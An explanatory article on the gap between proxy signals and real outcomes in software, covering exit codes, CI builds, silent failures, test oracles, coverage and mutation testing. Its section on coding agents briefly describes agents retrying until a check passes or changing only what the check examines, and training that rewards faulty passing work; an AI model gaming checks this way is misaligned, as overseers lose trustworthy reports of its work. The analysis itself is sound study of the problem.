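# Signs of success and real outcomes in judging software and the work of coding agents: exit codes, test suites and end-to-end checks

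## What is the difference between a sign that software works and software that works?

Most judgements about software rest on signals that are easy to observe, such as a program ending without reporting an error, a batch of automatic tests passing, or a programmer or AI system announcing that the job is done. People want results that are harder to observe, such as a correct payroll or a hospital still having its records after a disk fails. The *outcome* is the result the work was meant to achieve. A *proxy signal* is anything easy to observe that people take as evidence of the outcome. The two agree most of the time, which is why people use the signal, but the signal can look the same when the work has not achieved the outcome.

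A nightly backup illustrates the difference. At two every morning, a script dumps a database (writes its entire contents to a file), compresses the file and stores the result on another machine. In the morning, the administrator sees that the script reported success and that there is a new file with the right date and about the same size as yesterday's. These are proxy signals. The desired outcome is that somebody can restore the data after the original is lost, by loading the file into an empty server and finding the orders and accounts in it. A file with the right name and date can contain only half the database, for instance if the dump stopped early and the script reported only that the compression had succeeded. A trial restore would reveal this, but it requires a spare server and some hours.

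### Why people rely on proxies

The disk failure that puts the backup to use may be years away, so the administrator cannot wait for it to find out whether the backup works. Proxies are fast, cheap and repeatable. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) lists these as the strengths of checks written in code, and describes human graders as the gold standard for quality but slow and expensive. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024) argues that people testing by hand cannot keep up with code that changes every few hours, and that imperfect tests that a team runs often are far better than perfect ones that it never writes.

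*Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) uses data from the contractor TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs to argue that errors cost more to correct the later they are found. The data came from an era when design, coding and testing were long, separate phases, so costs may not rise in the same way for a team that releases daily. But if later corrections still cost more, even a rough early signal is useful.

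Outcomes are also hard to attribute. If sales drop in a month when a team released sixty changes, the team cannot tell from the sales figures alone which change was responsible. A test that failed right after one change narrows the search to that change. An A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares what they do, makes it easier to link real outcomes to a change. But as Anthropic notes, it takes days or weeks, needs enough traffic, and covers only changes already released to users.

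### From a clean exit to years of use

The everyday signals are these:

- An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends. Zero means success for the vast majority of commands, according to GNU's *Exit status*, a manual page for a widely used set of basic commands, which also lists fourteen with conventions of their own.
- A build turns source code into a program that can run. Developers call a build "green" when all its steps succeeded, usually including the tests.
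- Continuous integration (CI) is the automatic building and testing of every change as developers merge it into the shared code, which in Fowler's definition each of them does at least daily.
- A unit test runs one small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one.
- An integration test does the same for several pieces joined together, say the backup script and a real database.
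- An end-to-end check runs the whole system as its user would and examines the final result. NASA, in its guidance on verifying spacecraft and other products, wants the last such test on the actual flight hardware, in flight configuration, before launch.

Each signal supports a claim, and the claims differ in strength. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | For the nightly backup |
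|---|---|
| The process ended normally | The script returned zero |
| The code compiled | The machine could parse every line (a script has no separate compile step) |
| The tests passed | The script dumped and compressed a small sample database correctly |
| The whole workflow ran | Somebody loaded last night's file into an empty server and found the data |
| The person who asked for the work accepted it | The owner of the data inspected the restored copy and agreed that it would do |
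| It kept working in use | Two years on, with ten times the data, a restore after a real loss succeeded |

Any of these claims can hold while the next one fails. At the lowest level, a build script can end normally even though nothing compiled, meaning that no code was translated into a form the machine can run. This can happen when the script returns the number of compile errors as its exit code, a habit that the C library manual of GNU, a free-software project, warns against. The system keeps only eight bits of the number, so 256 errors reach the calling program as 0, which signals success.

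Code that compiles can fail its tests. Fowler illustrates this with an invented example. While he adds a feature that calls a function, a colleague moves some of that function's logic into the places that call it. The colleague corrects every call in the shared code, but Fowler's new call isn't there yet. When Fowler combines the two sets of changes, the code builds but a test fails.

A workflow can be broken even when the tests pass, most simply because no test covers the broken part. In a dialogue from a textbook chapter on Cisco Press's site, a developer called Tim protests that he ran the tests, and his colleague Lisa answers that she had no time to write any. Rerunning the existing tests would not have exposed the defect in her code, but running the program through that code could have.

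A customer can reject software even if its workflow runs from beginning to end. Boehm gives the example of a requirement that a system provide "real-time response to status queries". If the supplier's system answers every query correctly in one minute, but the customer had two seconds in mind, the system is of no use to the customer.

Acceptance also covers only how the software behaved up to the day it was accepted. A program with a memory leak keeps taking memory without releasing it, so it can answer everything correctly during an afternoon's trial and run out of memory three weeks later.

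The table ranks its rows by strength of evidence, but a stronger row does not logically imply the weaker ones. A customer can accept a program that nobody tested, and a program can stay in use for years with a failing test that its developers have learned to ignore.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

Every check needs some means of deciding whether an observed result is right. Testers call this a *test oracle*. It can be an expected value written into the test, an earlier version of the program, a formal specification or a person who looks at the screen. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey of the research, define it as a function *D* that takes a record *a* of what the tester did to the system and what the tester then observed, and returns true or false. The function is partial, meaning that for some records it gives no verdict at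 all. They set beside it an ideal oracle *G*, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer and which nobody possesses except in trivial cases. Two properties follow:

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*: whatever the oracle accepts is in fact right.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*: whatever is in fact right, the oracle accepts.

A check breaches soundness when it reports success although the outcome was not achieved (a *false pass*), and completeness when it reports failure although the outcome was achieved (a *false fail*). Either property alone is easy to get, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but Barr and colleagues state that oracles cannot in general be both. For the backup, a check that only looks for a file will pass one containing only half the database, and a check that requires a file at least as large as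 yesterday's will fail on the morning after somebody deletes old records.

The terms for wrong test results vary and can mislead. The testers' glossary reproduced in imbus' *false negative result* calls a false pass a "false negative", because the test was meant to find a defect and found none. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses "miss" and "false alarm" and gives an example of each. In the miss, a program that adds 2 and 2 and gets 4 passes its test, even though it took ten hours. In the false alarm, a network printer fails a test that expects a page within a minute, because it was correctly finishing a long document that another computer had sent first.

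Kaner, who taught software testing, follows his colleague Doug Hoffman in thinking both errors are unavoidable, because nobody can specify the complete state a system should end up in. A tester who specifies the expected sum and the time allowed to compute it has still not specified what memory should contain or which files the program should leave alone. The tester also couldn't check the whole state afterwards, because each diagnostic command changes the state that the next one examines.

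Some practitioners are more confident in passing tests. *Continuous Integration (CI)*, a page on a website about ways of managing shared code, claims that tests are "never green (passing) incorrectly", though they often fail incorrectly. That is roughly true if "green" means only that the comparisons in the test gave the expected results, but false if it means that the software works properly. The same page describes a problem that functional tests would miss.

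Grading can also wrongly fail a lot of correct work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks for AI systems, partly because the grading penalised an answer of 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991… The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading, but it also fixed unclear tasks and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, so the grading fixes don't account for all of the gain.

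### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

Boehm's customer got slow status queries, which the written requirement did not rule out. Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether it is what people needed. According to GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, Boehm phrased the two questions in 1984 as "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" At NASA, engineers and technicians generally run verification tests in a controlled environment, where they can trace a failure to its cause, while validation takes place under realistic or simulated conditions and concerns use by typical users.

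Most signals that are easy to get belong to verification. A unit test compares code with what the test's author wrote down, so if the author misunderstood the need, the test contains the same misunderstanding. One remedy is to put more of the need into the specification. Boehm replaces "real-time response" with measurable limits of 2 seconds for one type of query, 10 seconds for another and 2 minutes for a third. The backup's specification can be improved in the same way. A worthless file can satisfy "Store a compressed dump every night." It is much harder to satisfy "By six each morning, hold a copy from which an operator can restore all of yesterday's orders within two hours" without achieving the outcome. The new specification still needs validation, because the business might not survive a two-hour stop.

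In an acceptance test, whoever asked for the work should consider both questions. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, published by ISTQB, an international body that certifies testers, defines acceptance testing as formal testing with respect to user needs as well as requirements. NASA uses the term more narrowly, for a smaller set of checks that it repeats on every flight unit to show that the workmanship conforms to a design it has already verified. "It passed acceptance" may therefore mean that the customer is satisfied, or only that this unit was built to the design.

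People can also disagree about whose need counts. In a customer service test from the benchmark τ²-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and used it to help a passenger. The benchmark scored this as a failure, and the airline might well see it that way too, but Anthropic calls it a better solution for the user.

### When the worker is a coding agent

A *coding agent* is a language model (an AI system that generates text) that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop to finish a task. Its final message is another proxy signal. Anthropic's guide illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The example can be taken further, because the database record is itself only a proxy for a seat on the plane.

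Test results can play a larger role in a coding agent's work than in a human programmer's, where they mostly add to other information people have. The agent uses them as feedback when it runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Developers can also use them as a reward in training, adjusting a model towards the attempts that scored well. Test results often determine the final score as well. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real problem reports from Python projects and counts a solution as correct if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still do.

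This kind of feedback can help a lot when the check is thorough. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, one agent writes a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, and a separate grader fetches every source and looks for each quotation in it. The grader notices that the brief cites a press release where the task required a company's annual report, and the first agent then finds the report.

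With a weaker check, retrying until it passes turns some visible failures into false passes, even though the check itself gets no worse. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent solves a kind of task correctly on 30% of attempts, and that the check passes every correct attempt and one in ten wrong ones. Out of 100 single attempts, 30 are correct and pass, 7 are wrong and pass, and 63 fail, so somebody knows to look at them. If the agent instead retries each task until the check passes, and the attempts are independent, all 100 tasks end with a pass but about 19 of them are wrong (7 out of every 37 passes). On harder tasks, where only 2% of attempts are correct, about 83 of the 100 passes would be wrong.

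Real attempts are not independent, because an agent can read an error message and respond to it. It may fix the actual fault, which improves on these figures, or change only what the check examines, which makes them worse. If developers also train the agent on the check, they reward faulty work that passes along with correct work, and whatever the faulty work has in common becomes more frequent. A final score from the same check would count all the faulty work that passes as successful.

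## What does an exit code of zero, or a green build, establish?

A program's author chooses which events produce which exit code, so zero means only that the program encountered nothing its author had decided to treat as an error. A green build is weaker evidence, because it may involve a hundred commands. Several layers of software reduce their exit codes to a single pass or fail, and each layer can drop a failure.

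### How many exit codes become one verdict

The first layer is usually a shell, which reads commands from a script and starts them in turn. When a command fails, Bash, the usual shell on Linux, runs the next one by default, and the script's exit code is that of the last command it ran. If a backup command fails and the last line prints "Backup finished", the script returns zero because the print command succeeded.

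Developers can put `set -e` near the top of a script to make Bash stop at the first command that returns a non-zero code. But Bash does not stop if the failing command is in an `if` condition or comes before `||`, which means "if that failed, do this instead". A line ending in `|| true` always succeeds because `true` always returns zero.

The next layer is the CI service. Gallaba, Macho and colleagues (2018), in *Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data*, describe how one, Travis CI, worked. Each build consisted of one or more jobs, and each job ran a series of commands in its own environment. If a preparatory command returned a non-zero code, Travis stopped the job and labelled it "errored". If a command in the main phase did, Travis labelled the job "failed". A job passed only if every phase ended with zero. A project that tested its code on every combination of four Ruby versions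 and three Java versions had twelve jobs, and a failure in any of them turned the build red unless the developers had marked that job `allow_failure`.

The meaning of a green result also depends on what the jobs were for. GitHub Actions, now the dominant service on the code-hosting site GitHub, runs *workflows*, which can do anything from compiling code to labelling bug reports. *Stuck on Red?* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 154,846 workflows by purpose. Only 43.3% ran tests or benchmarks, so a green tick from any of the others is not evidence that tests passed.

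### The dump that failed and returned zero

The central line of the nightly backup script might be:

`pg_dump appdb | gzip > nightly.sql.gz`

`pg_dump` writes out the PostgreSQL database `appdb` as text. The pipe (the vertical bar) sends that text to `gzip`, which compresses it, and the shell saves the result in a file. Each program returns an exit code, but by default Bash reports only the code of the last one, `gzip`.

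If somebody has changed the database password, `pg_dump` prints an error, sends no text and returns 1. `gzip` then compresses the empty input into a valid 20-byte archive and returns 0, so the whole line counts as a success. `gzip -t`, which tests an archive for damage, finds none. If the connection instead drops halfway through, the archive is larger and still valid, but it contains only half the database. In both cases, yesterday's good copy is lost if it had the same name, because the shell empties the output file before either program starts.

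With `set -o pipefail`, the line returns the code of the rightmost command that failed, or zero if none did, so the failed dump now produces a 1. But the useless file is still there, and without `set -e` or an explicit test the script continues to its next line. If that line is the last one and copies the 20-byte file to another machine, the script still returns zero.

No shell option helps when every program runs without error but the result is wrong. If a setting directs the script to a test server that also has a database named `appdb`, both programs correctly return zero after saving the wrong data. A dump of the right database can also be unusable. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes dump files that existed, had a plausible size, began with the expected statement and matched their recorded checksums. None of them would load, because quotation marks and line breaks were garbled, and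 one dump also lacked two data types that its tables needed. Both faults appeared within seconds of the first attempt to restore the files into an empty database.

### Other ways to lose a failure

A *silent failure* is a job that was marked successful but did not do all of its work. In *On the Illusion of Success*, Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025) collected 92 public reports of such failures from the issue tracker of GitLab, which makes a CI service, and sorted them into eleven categories, with some reports in more than one.

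| Category | Reports | What happened, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact errors | 26 | The job did not upload the files it was supposed to produce |
| Cache errors | 21 | Saving files for later jobs failed, with no warning in the log |
| Ignored exit codes | 17 | The script returned a non-zero code and the job passed anyway |
| Infrastructure configuration | 10 | The cluster of machines ended the job midway |
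| Security scan failures | 7 | The scanner lacked a component it needed |
| Skipped scripts | 7 | A misconfigured environment never ran the script |
| Problems after deployment | 6 | The new version was not available where the job had installed it |
| Ignored test failures | 3 | Tests failed and the job passed |
| Errors hidden by `curl` | 3 | An upload failed without a visible error |
| Invalid settings | 2 | A variable existed only for certain branches of the code |
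| Syntax errors | 1 | The service did not validate a configuration file stored separately |

The counts come from what people report to GitLab about GitLab, which stores artifacts and caches itself. A team whose script ends in `|| true` has no reason to report it to anyone, so the categories could rank quite differently in everyday work.

Several of these failures come from a narrow definition of success. Without the `--fail` option, `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, returns zero whenever it completes an exchange with a server, even if the server replies with an error page. The `--silent` option, which Aïdasso and colleagues blame, only hides messages and doesn't change the exit code. They also show the log of a job that was supposed to send incident reports to a team. The log looked successful except for a short fragment, `invalid_blocks`, which showed that a request had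 been rejected.

A server can also accept a request without having carried it out, and HTTP has a standard response for this, "202 Accepted". Similarly, a deployment command may return zero once a cluster has recorded which version to run, and that version may crash a minute later.

Some programs catch an error, log a warning and continue. That is sensible if the failed step was optional, such as fetching a decorative image. But if later steps depended on it, they run on missing data, and the only evidence is one line in a log that can be thousands of lines long.

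A test run can pass because it contains no tests. If a developer renames a directory and the test program no longer finds the tests in it, no test fails. The exit code then depends on the program. The Python tool `pytest` returns 5 when it collects no tests, while Go's `go test` prints a message that there are no test files and returns 0.

Developers can also make a build pass by removing the checks that fail. Gallaba and colleagues found one project, orbeon-forms, with 485 broken builds in a row over 423 days. A developer started skipping tests two commits (saved changes) before the builds began to pass again, with the message "For now, don't run integration and database tests".

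### Failure codes for ordinary results

Some programs return non-zero codes when nothing has gone wrong. `grep`, which searches text, returns 0 if it finds a match, 1 if it finds none and 2 if an error occurred, such as a missing file. `diff`, which compares files, returns 0 if they are identical, 1 if they differ and 2 if it could not compare them. Suppose the backup script uses `set -e` and searches the night's log for "ERROR". On a good night `grep` finds nothing and returns 1, so Bash stops the script and the check produces a false fail.

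`pipefail` can also cause false failures. A script might decompress the backup and pipe the output to `head -n 1` to read the first line. `head` stops reading after that line, so the decompressing program can't write the rest and exits with a non-zero code. The pipeline then counts as failed even though it printed the right line.

Adding `|| true`, a common reaction, removes the false failure, but it also turns `grep`'s exit code of 2 into a success, so the check passes on nights when the log does not exist. A better script treats 1 as "no match" and still stops on 2.

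### How often a green build hides a failure

Gallaba and colleagues analysed 3.7 million jobs from 1,276 open-source projects that used Travis CI. Of 496,240 passing builds, 59,904 (12%) contained at least one failed job that the developers had configured the service to ignore. In the median build of this kind, a quarter of the jobs had failed.

Not all of these are false passes. In the most extreme case, a build of rubycas-client, 33 of 38 jobs failed under `allow_failure`. The developers were adding support for more versions of Ruby and the web framework Rails, and they removed the setting after they had fixed the code. If their goal at the time was a program that worked on the versions they already supported, the green result was correct. But the study also found 23 projects that had `allow_failure` in every build they ever ran, including one with a five-year history.

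The paper's headline figure, that 9% of builds have a misleading or incorrect outcome, counts the same passing builds with ignored failures, now as a share of all builds, so it is not separate evidence. Gallaba and colleagues also count broken builds that developers ignored, which they identify by how many builds in a row stayed broken, but the 9% figure uses a threshold so high that no broken build qualifies. If every broken build that developers did not fix at once counts as misleading, the figure rises to 14%. That higher figure may include builds that failed correctly, whether developers ignored them or were still trying to fix them. Neither percentage measures how often software with a green build fails to work.

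Silent failures are harder to count than ignored jobs, which leave a record. To estimate how common they are, Aïdasso and colleagues looked for successful jobs that developers had rerun without changing the code or the build script. In data on 142,387 jobs from 81 projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, developers reran 11,808 of the 106,678 successful jobs, or 11%. The median delay before a rerun was 6.9 hours after a successful job, compared with 11.4 minutes after a failed one. The longer delay is consistent with a problem that people notice only when they find a file or a new version missing.

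A rerun is indirect evidence, though. The study assumes that developers rerun a successful job only because it did not finish its work. Engineers at TELUS supported this in interviews, but nobody inspected the 11,808 jobs to see what had gone wrong. The paper notes that somebody may also redeploy a program after a scheduled clean-up of the environment. Habit may matter too, since the best predictor of a rerun was how many of the developer's last five jobs had been reruns. Reruns like these could make the 11% estimate too high, but it could also be too low, because nobody reruns a job whose silent failure they haven't noticed.

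The share of passing runs that developers restart also varies a lot between settings. In *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI*, Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues (2020) recorded 3.3 million builds as they happened in late 2019. Developers restarted 9,707 of the 2.3 million that had passed, or about 0.4%. Aïdasso and colleagues found a rate more than twenty times higher at TELUS. They counted single jobs, while Durieux and colleagues counted whole builds and missed restarts that came within seconds, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Aïdasso and colleagues suspect that silent failures are more common where a company hosts its own CI service and related tools, as TELUS does.

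A build can also be green because it checks very little. *Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) takes its title from practitioners' name for the illusion of practising CI. The study covered 1,270 projects on Travis CI but found test coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, for only 51. Their average coverage was 79%, but one project had 4%. These 51 had signed up to a service that tracks coverage, so they may well test more than the rest. The study also found that 85% of the projects had at least one build that stayed broken for more than four days. If a team keeps working for days while its build is red, the next green build may not influence its decisions much either.

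### Builds that change colour while the code stays the same

A *flaky build* passes on one attempt and fails on another with the same code. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects, of which 155,488 (3.2%) were rerun. They excluded 102,878 of these, which were rerun only because GitHub holds back certain builds, such as those from first-time contributors, until a maintainer approves them. They found that 35,634 of the remaining 52,610 (67.73%) were flaky, which is about 0.7% of all builds.

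That 0.7% is a minimum, because a flaky build goes undetected if nobody reruns it. One rerun may not be enough, since 10,406 of the flaky builds needed more than one before the result changed, and some needed as many as 20.

Flaky tests, which the next section discusses, caused 65% of the flaky failures. Network problems caused 16%, and trouble fetching a project's dependencies caused 6%. A red build is therefore often weak evidence about the latest change. In their study of 30.9 million workflow runs from 2026, Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues looked at series of consecutive failures on projects' main branches. A third of these series began on the same commit that had just succeeded, and 42% ended without any change to the repository. In a sample of 100 logs, the most common cause of the series that ended this way was a network problem or an outside service.

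Rerunning a build is a reasonable response to a network fault, but it makes a green result weaker evidence. Suppose a change introduces a real defect that makes the build fail half the time, and the developer reruns it up to twice, stopping at the first success. The build ends up green with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. Someone who looks at it later may not know how many attempts it took. On Travis CI, a restart overwrote the record of the original run. GitHub keeps earlier attempts, but its standard data on a run covers only the last one, so Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues had to request 204,106 earlier attempts separately.

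### A release gate that passed without running its checks

In the cases so far, a failure occurred and some layer did not pass it on. Jeon's paper describes a faulty rule for passing a gate, a step that blocks a release unless certain checks pass. The gate was for software that searches stored sensor readings for specified conditions. Two of the checks tested for false positives, where the software reports a condition that is absent, and another eight tested for consistency.

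One of the databases that the checks read was not fully set up. The step that should have filled it with data caught the error, logged a warning and continued. Every check that needed the database then raised an error, and the gate recorded it as "unavailable". Neither of the two false-positive checks ran, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The gate passed after 48 seconds, and builds stayed green this way for about two weeks.

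The gate counted the violations among the checks that had produced a result and passed if there were none, so it passed when there were no results at all. A second rule combined the results of the checks that had run and failed the build only if the combination equalled "false". When no checks had run, the combination was a special value meaning "no answer", not "false", so this rule also passed the build.

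The repaired gate compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. It calculates the expected number from the check definitions, because a fixed number would be wrong as soon as somebody added a check. It also has a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a violation does.

| Checks expected | Checks run | Violations | Old verdict | New verdict |
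|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Pass | Unable to determine |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | Pass | Unable to determine |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | Violation | Violation |

`grep` and `diff` already make the same distinction with exit codes 0, 1 and 2. A gate can too, and a CI service that treats every non-zero code as a failure will then stop the release whether a check fails or cannot run. This causes more false failures, because an unavailable database now blocks a release even if the software is fine. Jeon's team applied the strict rule only in CI, so that developers could still run the checks offline.

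On the next run the build turned red, with the same six of eight checks that had passed for two weeks. It turned green again only after the team fixed the underlying problems and all the checks ran. Jeon recommends testing any such gate with an input for which no check runs, because tests in which every check produces a result cannot expose the fault.

Counting works only if the expected number is right. Another tool Jeon had written searched files for confidential names before each commit, but it left renamed files out of its list before it started counting. A renamed file containing such a name passed because the tool had counted no files to check. A full count also doesn't show that the checks are any good. One detector behind the repaired gate was triggering by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points, and the gate would still have passed if the detector had stopped triggering.

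All of this is one author's account of a private system, with the identifying details removed, so outsiders can't inspect the gate or confirm the two weeks. Jeon was also looking for such cases and didn't count the systems where he found none, so the paper doesn't show how common such gates are. The flaw in the rule doesn't depend on his account, though, because any check that passes when it counts zero violations will pass when it has examined nothing.

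## How much does a passing test suite tell you about correctness?

A *test suite* is the set of automated tests for a piece of software. If a build ran every test in the suite and reported each result accurately, a pass means that the software gave the expected results on the inputs tested. It doesn't show how the software handles other inputs, and it is only as reliable as the expected results, which can be wrong or too vague.

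### Most inputs go untried

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer running a billion tests a second could cover in under five seconds. A function that takes two such numbers has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and the same computer would need about 585 years. Most programs take far more than two numbers, and their behavior can also depend on the time, the network and whatever ran before.

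Dijkstra knew the remark was too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that his essay also discusses cases where testing can show there are no bugs, such as a function with a finite set of inputs, all of which a tester can try.

Jeffries calls the remark "formally correct, and completely misleading". He advocates Extreme Programming, a way of working that relies heavily on automatic tests. He argues that inspection and formal proof cannot give complete certainty either, and that testing, inspection and proof can each reduce errors to whatever level people are willing to pay for. He is right that certainty is the wrong standard. But a test exposes an error only when the program's output contradicts the expected result, so spending money on more inputs doesn't help when all the expected results are based on the same misunderstanding.

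### Where the expected result comes from

A computer can generate millions of inputs at random. It is much harder to say what the software should do with each of them, which Barr and colleagues call the test oracle problem and describe as a bottleneck for automatic testing. Their survey covers several ways of producing verdicts without a person:

- A specification or contract states conditions that every result must meet. For the nightly backup, the restored copy must have as many orders as the database had when the dump began.
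- A model is a simpler version of the system that predicts what the real one should do.
- Metamorphic testing compares related runs with each other. The tester backs up the database, adds one order and backs it up again. The second restored copy should contain exactly one more order than the first, and the tester doesn't need to know how many there were.

Each of these checks can miss a fault. The metamorphic check passes if both copies lack the same customer table, and the count passes if every order is present but has a price of zero. Barr and colleagues write that when no automatic method is good enough, the final judge is a human, who may know about informal expectations and the norms of the field. Someone who opens the restored copy will probably notice that every price is zero, even though no written requirement forbids it.

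### A backup test that passes without a backup

Suppose that a developer rewrites the backup script in Python and adds a test:

```python
def nightly_backup(db, path):
    with gzip.open(path, "wt") as file:
        copy_rows(db, file)

def test_nightly_backup(tmp_path):
    path = tmp_path / "nightly.sql.gz"
    nightly_backup(StandInDatabase(), path)
    assert path.exists()
```

`StandInDatabase` is an object that imitates the database and returns a few invented orders. Developers use stand-ins like this because a real database is slow and needs installing, whereas this test runs in milliseconds on any laptop. The last line is the oracle, and it checks only that a file exists.

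`gzip.open` creates the file before `copy_rows` has written anything, so the test passes even if `copy_rows` writes only half the orders, or none. The developer can fix this by making the test decompress the file and compare its contents with the invented orders.

The stricter test still can't detect an expired password, because it never connects to a real database. It also tries only the orders that the developer thought to include. If none of them has a line break in a customer's name, the test passes even when line breaks make the dump impossible to load. Jeon found this fault, among others, in dumps that had looked fine. The stand-in behaves the way its author believes the database behaves, so if that belief is wrong, the script can rely on the same mistake and still pass the test.

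### What a pass is worth

A test suite resembles a medical test, in that the meaning of a result depends on how common the condition is. Let *c* be the share of changes that are correct, *s* the chance that a correct change passes and *f* the chance that a wrong change passes. In every 100 changes, 100*cs* are correct and pass, and 100(1 − *c*)*f* are wrong and pass. The probability that a passing change is correct is therefore

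P(correct given pass) = *cs* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

A test suite might pass 95% of correct changes and 30% of wrong ones. If 80% of all changes are correct, the probability that a passing change is correct is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.06), or 93%. If only 30% are correct, that probability falls to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.21), or 58%. The last column of the table shows how often a failing change is correct.

| Share of changes that are correct | Correct given pass (*f* = 0.3) | Correct given pass (*f* = 0.05) | Correct given fail (*f* = 0.3) |
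|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 99% | 22% |
| 50% | 76% | 95% | 7% |
| 30% | 58% | 89% | 3% |
| 10% | 26% | 68% | 1% |

A pass from the same suite is weaker evidence on harder work, because fewer attempts are correct. A team that has learned to trust its suite on small corrections can be misled when it uses the suite to check a redesign. A failure is stronger evidence on harder work. In this example, almost all the failing changes on hard work are wrong, while more than a fifth of those on easy work are fine.

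The table probably understates the problem because it uses the same *f* in every row. A wrong attempt at an easy task often breaks something obvious, but a wrong attempt at a hard task may fail only under a rare combination of conditions that no test includes. If so, *f* rises as *c* falls.

Reducing false passes also helps more than reducing false fails. With 30% of changes correct, a suite that passed every correct change would raise the value of a pass only from 58% to 59%. Halving *f* to 0.15 would raise it to 73%. (All of this assumes one attempt per change, and the figures get worse if somebody retries until the tests pass.)

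To use the formula, a team has to estimate *c* and *f*. It can estimate *c* from its history by counting how many past changes later turned out to be wrong. Estimating *f* requires a supply of wrong changes, and the usual measures of suite quality are more or less indirect ways of estimating *f*.

### What coverage predicts

A test can't detect a mistake in a line it never runs, so coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, sets a minimum for *f*. Felidré and colleagues found an average coverage of 79%. At that level, at least 21% of mistakes would go undetected if they were spread evenly over the code.

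Tests with 100% coverage can still miss a complete failure. The weak backup test executes every line of `nightly_backup` and `copy_rows`, but it would still pass if `copy_rows` did nothing.

To find out how well coverage predicts whether a suite detects faults, researchers need many suites and many faults. They can create the faults with mutation testing, in which a tool makes one small change to the code, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement, and then runs the suite. The changed program is a *mutant*, and the suite "kills" it if at least one test fails. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

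Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, made 31,000 suites for five large Java programs by drawing tests at random from each program's own suite. They measured each suite's coverage and how many mutants it killed. Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, which also count the outcomes of decisions in the code, were no better at predicting how many mutants a suite killed. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested parts of a program, but that teams shouldn't use it as a target.

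A later paper that Holmes co-wrote, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), argues that suite size is not a confounding variable and that experimenters should not hold it fixed or otherwise manipulate it directly. A developer who wants to cover more code writes more tests, so the extra tests are part of how coverage improves a suite. Removing their effect removes some of the benefit the study was supposed to measure. Grouping random suites by size also produces comparisons that developers never face, such as a choice between two random sets of exactly 100 tests.

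The two papers address different questions. If a team raises coverage by writing real tests for code that had none, the suite will probably catch more faults. Somebody who knows only that a suite has 85% coverage can tell little about how many faults it would catch. They can tell even less if the team had to reach 85% to get its changes accepted, because the quickest way to reach such a target is to write tests that run code and check almost nothing.

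### What planted faults predict

A mutation score seems to estimate 1 − *f* directly, provided that mutants resemble the mistakes programmers make. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested whether they do, using 357 real faults from the histories of five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, the researchers compared suites that detected it with suites that did not. The suites that detected it tended to kill more mutants, independently of coverage.

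For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also detected mutants of the common kinds. Matching another 10% would have required stronger or new kinds of mutant. The remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants, for instance because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm.

So a mutation score can make a suite look better than it is. Suppose a suite kills 90% of mutants and catches 90% of the mistakes that resemble mutants, but only half of the 17% that don't. Its *f* is then 0.83 × 0.1 + 0.17 × 0.5, or about 17%, instead of the 10% you would infer from the score. The true figure could be higher, because the study used faults that developers had found, fixed and written a test for, which leaves out mistakes such as a misread requirement that nobody has noticed.

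Mutation scores can also understate how good a suite is. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them, and they lower the score even when the suite has missed nothing. Running the suite once for every mutant is also slow.

A cruder technique that takes less computation is to remove the body of a function, or *method*, and run the tests again. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, call a method *pseudo-tested* if the tests execute it but none of them fails when its body is removed. With the weak backup test, `copy_rows` is pseudo-tested. In the open-source Java projects they studied, the share of pseudo-tested methods was acceptable for unit tests but not for system tests, which execute large parts of the program at once. A test that runs the whole program can have very high coverage and still check only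 a small part of the result.

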